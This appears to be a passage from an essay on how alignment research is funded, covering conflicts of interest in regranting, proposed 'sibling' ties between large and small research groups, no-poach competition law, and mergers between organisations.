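Published criteria would help applicants decide whether to apply and make strange decisions easier to challenge, but they would not remove the bias by themselves. The Alignment Project's first criterion was relevance to its own objectives, and the project particularly welcomed proposals that matched the institute's research priorities. An assessor who followed the criteria perfectly would still have favoured the institute's view of the problem. Resolution could reserve part of its budget for approaches that none of its divisions pursue.

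Recusal, where a person with a conflict of interest takes no part in the decision, works best for personal ties. For example, Yoshua Bengio is on the advisory board of the Alignment Project, and LawZero, which he founded, was among its first grantees. The board advises on research direction, and there is no indication that he helped choose the grants. If he had been asked to, he could have recused himself.

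This does not work when everyone has the same conflict. All of Resolution's employees benefit if Resolution does well, so nobody on the staff could take over a decision about a rival. It would be better to settle the procedure before the first difficult case. In the forum discussion *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*, someone responsible for earlier grants to independent AI safety researchers expected to have a more formal policy only by the next round.

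An outside panel could judge an organisation's rivals more fairly, provided its members don't all share the organisation's outlook. Two of the Alignment Project's seven advisers, Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, praise the search for provable guarantees of alignment, an approach the institute itself was pursuing. Others have different interests. Two work on human cognition, and Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research.

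Panels also take time. If three reviewers each spent three hours on each of 108 successful proposals for $50,000, they would need 972 hours in total, more than half of one person's working year, plus the time to review unsuccessful proposals. Resolution could let its own researchers approve small grants quickly and use a panel for larger ones and for any application from a competitor or critic.

Coefficient could also fix the share of the grant that Resolution has to pass on. Without a fixed share, any money Resolution gave to outside groups would leave it less for its own staff and computing, and the regranting budget would be easy to cut if costs rose. With a fixed share, Resolution might fund weak projects to use up the money, but Coefficient could avoid this by letting Resolution carry unspent money into the next year or return it.

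When it was called Open Philanthropy, Coefficient ran an open competition to fund other organisations' grantmaking, described in its *Regranting Challenge*. It looked for programmes with clear goals, some record of progress and cost-effective projects to support with more money. Resolution has no record of regranting yet, although its founders can point to the Alignment Project. Coefficient could ask for evidence on all three points before it increased the budget.

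The most useful protection for applicants is probably a second place to apply. Suppose that Resolution would fund a good proposal outside its own research 20 percent of the time, and that another funder would independently fund it 30 percent of the time. With both routes open, the chance of getting a grant is

1 − 0.8 × 0.7

or 44 percent. If the other funder sends all alignment applicants to Resolution, the chance falls back to 20 percent. Coefficient should therefore keep considering direct applications from groups that Resolution has turned down.

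Even so, a right to apply to Coefficient may be of little use to applicants who need less than Project Tailwind's minimum. They would have to apply instead to a Manifund regrantor, BlueDot or an open grant round. The second funder also needs to form its own opinion, because if it calls Resolution for a reference, the same people will in effect have judged the applicant twice.

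## Formal sibling relationships between large and small organisations

In a formal sibling relationship, a large and a small organisation would stay independent but agree to share resources or information, or to support one another with funders. The relationship would last longer than a regrant, which is a single transfer of money, after which the two organisations may have no further contact. Resolution suggested such relationships when it launched in June 2026, though its founders left most of the details open.

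### What Resolution promised and what it hoped

Resolution's founders would be hiring potential founders of other organisations and did not plan to train junior researchers. They saw sibling relationships partly as a way to offset the effect of this on the field. Resolution said it was talking to several organisations, some not yet public, that work on alignment theory but put more effort into training researchers and building the field. It thought "solid sibling relationships" with them would help, and hoped that formal relationships would also reduce the funding advantage of large organisations.

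Only two parts of the proposal come close to promises. Resolution said it would argue strongly to funders on behalf of smaller organisations, and that it would normally publish its work openly and quickly, after checking whether anyone could misuse it. It only hopes to share its tools for automated research, because security rules may prevent that. It also only hopes to set up the formal relationships, and the proposal gives no terms, partners or dates for them.

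Outsiders cannot tell whether Resolution has kept its promise to argue for small organisations, because conversations with funders are private. Taken literally, the promise also lasts only until Resolution starts regranting, which it now has a budget to do, though the founders probably did not mean that they would then stop. They also said they would encourage smaller organisations to grow, but this is little help to a group of five that works best at that size.

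No sibling agreement was publicly known by early December 2026, and Resolution had not publicly named a sibling. Its launch announcement mentioned the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and Simplex, two theory groups that are also expanding, but did not call them siblings. ARC works on heuristic arguments, which explain a model's behaviour mathematically without a full proof. Simplex applies computational mechanics, a theory from physics about how systems predict what comes next. Both subjects are on Resolution's list of areas it might work on itself or share with others, so each group could become Resolution's partner, its competitor for researchers, or both.

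Resolution has added little since. In August 2026 it advertised through Astral Codex Ten for a chief operating officer who would help raise about ten times as much money and build stronger partnerships with leading AI companies. The advertisement did not mention partnerships with smaller nonprofits, though it was short. Irving told 80,000 Hours that Resolution was not "the only game in town" and would publish ideas that someone else might use to solve the problem. Open publication helps every group, with or without an agreement, but brings none of them money.

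### Help with raising money

The simplest relationship is a referral. A researcher at the large organisation introduces a small group to a funder and passes on written notes about its work. The small group has to show the large organisation its plans and unfinished results, and in return gets the introduction and fewer questions from the funder. The large organisation gives some of an experienced researcher's time and risks a little of its credibility. It gains a stronger peer and some influence over what the field works on.

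Good notes could make a real difference to the smallest grant worth assessing. At Coefficient Giving's rate of $7,900 an hour, a 40-hour assessment that ends in a grant one time in four pays only above about $1.27 million. Suppose that notes cut the work to 15 hours and that half of the referred applicants succeed. The funder then spends 30 hours for each grant it makes, and the threshold falls to about $240,000. That would bring many small organisations within reach, though not a researcher who needs $50,000. (The 15 hours and the better odds are invented.)

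Some large organisations already have such notes. In the Alignment Project, for example, UK AISI helped 101 shortlisted applicants improve their proposals but funded only 60, so experts had already examined 41 proposals that did not receive funding. With the applicants' permission, a research organisation in that position could send its notes to other funders at almost no extra cost.

For a well-connected organisation, a referral may be worth nearly as much as a regranting budget. Manifund mostly avoids giving budgets to existing grantmakers, and notes that people who can already recommend grants to philanthropists may add less with their own budget. Resolution's leaders can probably make such recommendations, since Coefficient trusted them with its largest technical safety grant. If they recommend a small group to Coefficient, Coefficient might fund it without Resolution spending any money.

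A joint proposal goes further, because the two organisations apply together and state in the budget how much each will receive. The small group contributes a skill that the large one lacks, or independently checks its results, and benefits from the large one's track record. The large organisation gets a specialist without hiring one, but gives up some control of the budget. In 2024 METR, which measures what AI systems can do, won funding for a joint project with RAND, a much larger research organisation. This shows that such proposals can succeed, but METR was already well known by then, so it doesn't show how much they would help an unknown group.

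A stand-alone $500,000 proposal from a small group justifies about 63 hours of a Coefficient grantmaker's time. As part of a large organisation's $10 million proposal, the same work might add only a few hours to an assessment the funder would make anyway. However, the funder has to fix the small group's share in advance, as with a regranting budget, or the large organisation may cut it. The funder should also pay the small group directly, so that the group can show its next funder a grant in its own name.

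A large organisation could also act as a small group's fiscal sponsor. This lets the group start before it has set up a legal entity, and the sponsor usually takes a fee for handling the administration and taking on the legal risk. A funder still has to decide whether the research is good. Specialist sponsors such as Ashgro can do the same job and have no research of their own to favour, so a research organisation is the better choice mainly when the group also wants to work alongside its staff.

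### Shared tools, security and staff

Resolution could share most of its instructions and tools for automated research with a sibling organisation as ordinary software. The sibling would save months of engineering, and Resolution would get error reports and improvements from people who use the tools on different problems.

Access to secure computers is harder to share but could save much more. Suppose again that adequate security costs $2 million a year. If Resolution has sixty researchers and lets in five groups of five, splitting the cost equally among all 85 people comes to about $23,500 each. A group of five would pay about $118,000 instead of $2 million, and Resolution's own bill would fall to about $1.4 million. Each new group would add some cost, though, because someone has to vet its staff and watch its accounts.

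The AI company that supplies the models also has to agree. It would probably be more willing if visitors worked on Resolution's machines under Resolution's rules, instead of copying anything to their own. The small groups would then depend on Resolution for access, and Resolution's security staff could see what they were doing. A group that intends to look for errors in Resolution's research may not want that.

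Staff exchanges need less equipment. A researcher from a small group could spend three months at Resolution, or one of Resolution's could help a training organisation supervise its students. The small group would temporarily lose a staff member, which is serious if it has only four, but would gain new ideas and contacts. Resolution would learn about research outside its own divisions. It could also give junior researchers it does not employ some contact with experienced ones, which would partly address its founders' worry about the people they do not plan to train.

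Any exchange carries the risk that a visitor will decide to stay, and the difference in pay increases that risk. Timaeus offered between $70,000 and $140,000 a year for jobs starting in April 2025. A small group paying those salaries would have trouble getting its best people back from Resolution.

### Hiring rules and competition law

An agreement not to recruit each other's staff, the obvious protection, would probably be illegal. US competition authorities treat such agreements between employers as unlawful in themselves unless a genuine collaboration reasonably requires them, and can bring criminal charges. Being a nonprofit is no defence. In 2019 Duke University agreed to pay $54.5 million to settle a lawsuit claiming that it and the University of North Carolina had agreed not to hire each other's medical staff. Duke denied wrongdoing. The same laws cover agreements to keep salaries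 at the same level. The British competition authority has also warned employers against both practices, which matters to Resolution because some of its researchers work from London.

These laws are justified because an agreement between two organisations not to compete for staff harms researchers. Somebody earning $90,000 at a small group would lose the chance of a much better salary, and might leave alignment research for an AI company that had not signed the agreement.

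Sibling organisations can still reduce the damage when a researcher leaves the small group. If a replacement with a salary of $140,000 takes six months to find and train, the small group could easily lose $70,000 worth of work. A funder that supports both organisations could cover this loss and leave the researcher free to move. The small group could also use longer grants to offer longer contracts, or the two organisations could share a researcher, each paying for half of the person's time.

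An exchange agreement might lawfully bar the host from recruiting a visitor during the visit, because the small group might not send anyone without that protection. The clause would have to be narrow, and both organisations would need a lawyer to check it. A promise never to hire anyone who had taken part would be much harder to defend.

The table compares these ties with the sources of the advantage that earlier sections described.

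| Tie | Source of the advantage it reduces | Source it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Referral with assessment notes | Scarce grantmaker time, reliance on familiar people | Fixed costs, pay |
| Joint proposal with named shares | Scarce grantmaker time, lack of past grants | Pay, dependence on one main donor |
| Fiscal sponsorship | Fixed costs of administration | Scarce grantmaker time, pay |
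| Shared tools, computers and security | Fixed costs of security and engineering | Pay, lack of past grants |
| Staff exchange | Reliance on familiar people | Fixed costs, pay |
| Payment for replacing staff | Some of the harm from higher pay elsewhere | The pay gap itself, scarce grantmaker time |

None of these ties closes the pay gap, which would require a larger budget for the small group. They also do not make the field less dependent on Coefficient Giving, and referrals from Resolution might make it more dependent, because Coefficient is the funder Resolution knows best.

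### What prominent partners did for biotechnology firms

The best-known evidence on endorsements comes from a 1999 study of young biotechnology firms by Toby Stuart, Ha Hoang and Ralph Hybels, published in *Administrative Science Quarterly*. Investors find such firms hard to judge because a new drug takes years to reach the market. The researchers therefore expected investors to look at who else had chosen to work with a firm.

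In a large sample of firms backed by venture capital, those with prominent alliance partners or prominent companies among their investors went public sooner, and at higher valuations, than otherwise comparable firms. Much of the benefit seemed to come from the partner's status, beyond any practical help the partner gave.

This is encouraging for small alignment groups, whose work is also hard to judge in advance. But prominent companies choose their partners carefully and may have noticed strengths that the researchers could not measure, so some of the firms' success could be due to their own quality. The study also measured success in raising money, which is weak evidence that the firms went on to make better drugs. If status alone brings in money, a sibling relationship could give a weak group more funding than its work deserves.

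The comparison with Resolution is also loose because Resolution could call ten groups its siblings without spending anything. A drug company that forms an alliance or buys shares usually commits money, and loses some of it if the young firm fails. Funders would learn more from a referral if Resolution made only a few each year, or if it put some of its own regranting budget into the same project. Resolution is a new organisation, so for now the value of its endorsement depends on what funders think of Irving and his colleagues.

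### Groups that started inside larger ones

AI safety has no well-documented sibling agreement between a large and a small organisation, but some successful groups began with help from a larger one. Apollo Research started in 2023 with Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, as its fiscal sponsor. Rethink Priorities worked on subjects such as animal welfare and global priorities and did not test AI models for deception, so it had little reason to steer or compete with Apollo's research. Apollo could hire and begin work before building its own administration, and it later became a separate organisation.

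Rethink Priorities, Apollo's fiscal sponsor, solved an administrative problem for a group that could already attract funding. The sponsorship does not explain how Apollo got its money. Its main early funders, Coefficient and SFF, presumably backed its founders and their plan. An unknown group with the same sponsor might have raised little money.

METR grew out of a closer relationship, having begun in 2022 as a team inside ARC. The team, led by Beth Barnes, tested whether AI models had dangerous abilities, while the rest of ARC worked on theory. According to 80,000 Hours, Irving had earlier hired Barnes at OpenAI, where she ran experiments in which people debated physics problems in front of a judge.

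ARC announced in September 2023 that its evaluations team would become independent, and the team took the name METR that December. Researchers and journalists now widely use METR's measurements of AI progress. ARC gave up a team that was attracting a lot of attention, which a host concerned about its next grant might not have done. It probably helped that the two teams needed different skills and were not competing for the same theorists.

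BetaKit reports that LawZero, a more recent case, began inside Mila, a Quebec AI institute that Yoshua Bengio also founded, and that many of its researchers have ties to Mila. LawZero later won its government funding under its own name. But Bengio is one of the world's most famous AI researchers, and governments might have backed him wherever he started.

These three are successes, and there is no list of the groups that started inside a larger organisation and failed or never left. They also had a host from the beginning, whereas Resolution's siblings would already be independent when they joined. The cases are therefore better evidence about how to leave a large partner than about what a small group gains from joining one. Apollo and METR both left and kept their research, and a sibling agreement should guarantee that its smaller members can do the same.

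### When the partner becomes a gatekeeper

A referral helps the groups that get one but can hurt the rest. Suppose 100 small groups want money and half of them deserve it. A large organisation knows 25 of the deserving groups and 25 of the undeserving ones. It recommends 20 of the deserving groups it knows and, by mistake, 5 of the undeserving ones. A funder can then trust its referrals fairly well, because 20 of the 25 groups it recommends, or 80 percent, deserve the money.

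Of the other 75 groups, only 30 (40 percent) deserve funding. Fifty of the 75 have never met the large organisation, and half of those 50 still deserve funding. But if the funder cannot tell them apart from the groups that the large organisation turned down, it will give them all a 40 percent chance. A funder that considers only groups with at least an even chance of deserving funding would then exclude the 50 because other groups had formed ties with the large organisation.

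The funding advantage would then be no smaller. Large organisations would still have an advantage over small ones, and small organisations with a large sibling would also have one over those without. A group in Lagos or Jakarta could easily end up worse off than if Resolution had never recommended anybody.

A funder can prevent much of this by asking which groups the large organisation considered. A missing referral then counts against a group only if somebody examined its work. In the example, only 5 of the 25 rejected groups deserve the money, so a rejection would be very damaging. The small group should therefore be able to read the notes about it, correct mistakes and add a reply. The notes should also separate facts from opinions. A funder can use a fact such as "I supervised her for a year" even if it disagrees with the writer about which research is promising.

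The agreement should also leave each group free to approach any funder by itself, and funders should keep some money for groups that nobody has referred. This takes more of the grantmakers' time, which reduces the time savings that made referrals attractive. A funder could limit the extra work by examining a random sample of unreferred applicants. If they turn out to be as good as the referred ones, the funder is relying on referrals too much.

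### Keeping a small group's research its own

A sibling may also start to work on whatever its partner likes, without being told to. If Resolution lends computers to projects that fit its interests and writes more favourable notes about them, a sensible director will propose more of them. After a few years, the siblings could be following much the same research plan while their funders believe they are paying for several different ones.

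A small group's best protection is not to depend too much on its partner. It could limit the money and services it gets from any one sibling to, say, a quarter of its budget, which most groups could survive losing, though it would be painful. The agreement should also give the group access to shared tools for a fixed period, whatever it studies, as long as it follows the security rules.

A sibling that has built its experiments around Resolution's computers would also need protection when that period ends, perhaps six months' notice and help moving its data. Irving made a similar point about Resolution's own staff when he told 80,000 Hours that even if one approach began to look much better than the others, it would be wrong to cut off the people working on the rest at the last minute.

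Criticism is harder to protect, because a group that relies on Resolution for referrals has the same reason to keep quiet as someone applying to it for a grant. Irving wants Resolution to celebrate evidence that alignment is difficult as much as evidence of success. He pointed out that some of the most famous results in theoretical computer science show why certain methods cannot work, though such results are easier to celebrate when they come from your own organisation.

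In the same interview, Irving described how Robert Moses, a New York official, wrote clauses into state laws that gave him more power than the legislators realised. Irving thought an equally skilled opponent would have exposed the trick. He was discussing how to keep AI systems in check, but the point also applies to research organisations. Other theorists are best able to find a flaw in Resolution's theory, and some of the best would be working for its siblings.

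A sibling agreement should say that each organisation may publish what it likes about the other. The difficult exception is Resolution's check for research that somebody could misuse. If the check covers work done with shared tools, Resolution could delay a critical paper for months, even with good intentions. A 30-day deadline would help, as would an outside reviewer to settle disagreements. The agreement should also let a group keep its computers and its place in a joint grant after criticising its partner.

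### When siblings merge

Closely related organisations can end up as one, as happened when Timaeus became part of Resolution instead of its sibling. When Timaeus launched in 2023, it described its main focus as research and research training. It also ran online seminars and tried to interest academics in alignment. This made it the kind of organisation that Resolution later wanted as a sibling.

According to the Walton Family Foundation's *Nonprofit Mergers*, charities and their funders may consider a merger when an organisation cannot otherwise survive, or when two organisations provide the same services in the same place. Neither reason obviously applied to Timaeus, which had recent funding from Coefficient and its own research programme. The foundation also describes mergers as a way for organisations to grow, which fits the founders' reasons much better.

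Other small groups will face the same choice. Irving invites researchers whose subject is missing from Resolution's list to propose it anyway, and he thinks an area can do well there with only a few people. A team of three that joined could keep its subject, earn more and stop applying for grants. If staying independent also means lacking good tools and secure computers, many teams will join. Resolution is least sure about the part of the proposal that involves sharing these with siblings, but that part may matter most for keeping small groups separate, because it would remove one of the main reasons to merge.

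A sibling agreement can make sure that the smaller organisation can refuse a merger, but it can't stop a merger that both organisations want, and it shouldn't try to. The smaller organisation should keep its own board, bank account and name, and own the code and data it produces with shared tools. Before it agrees to a merger, its funders should say how much they would give it if it stayed independent. For most alignment theory groups, that means asking Coefficient Giving, which would pay for the research either way.
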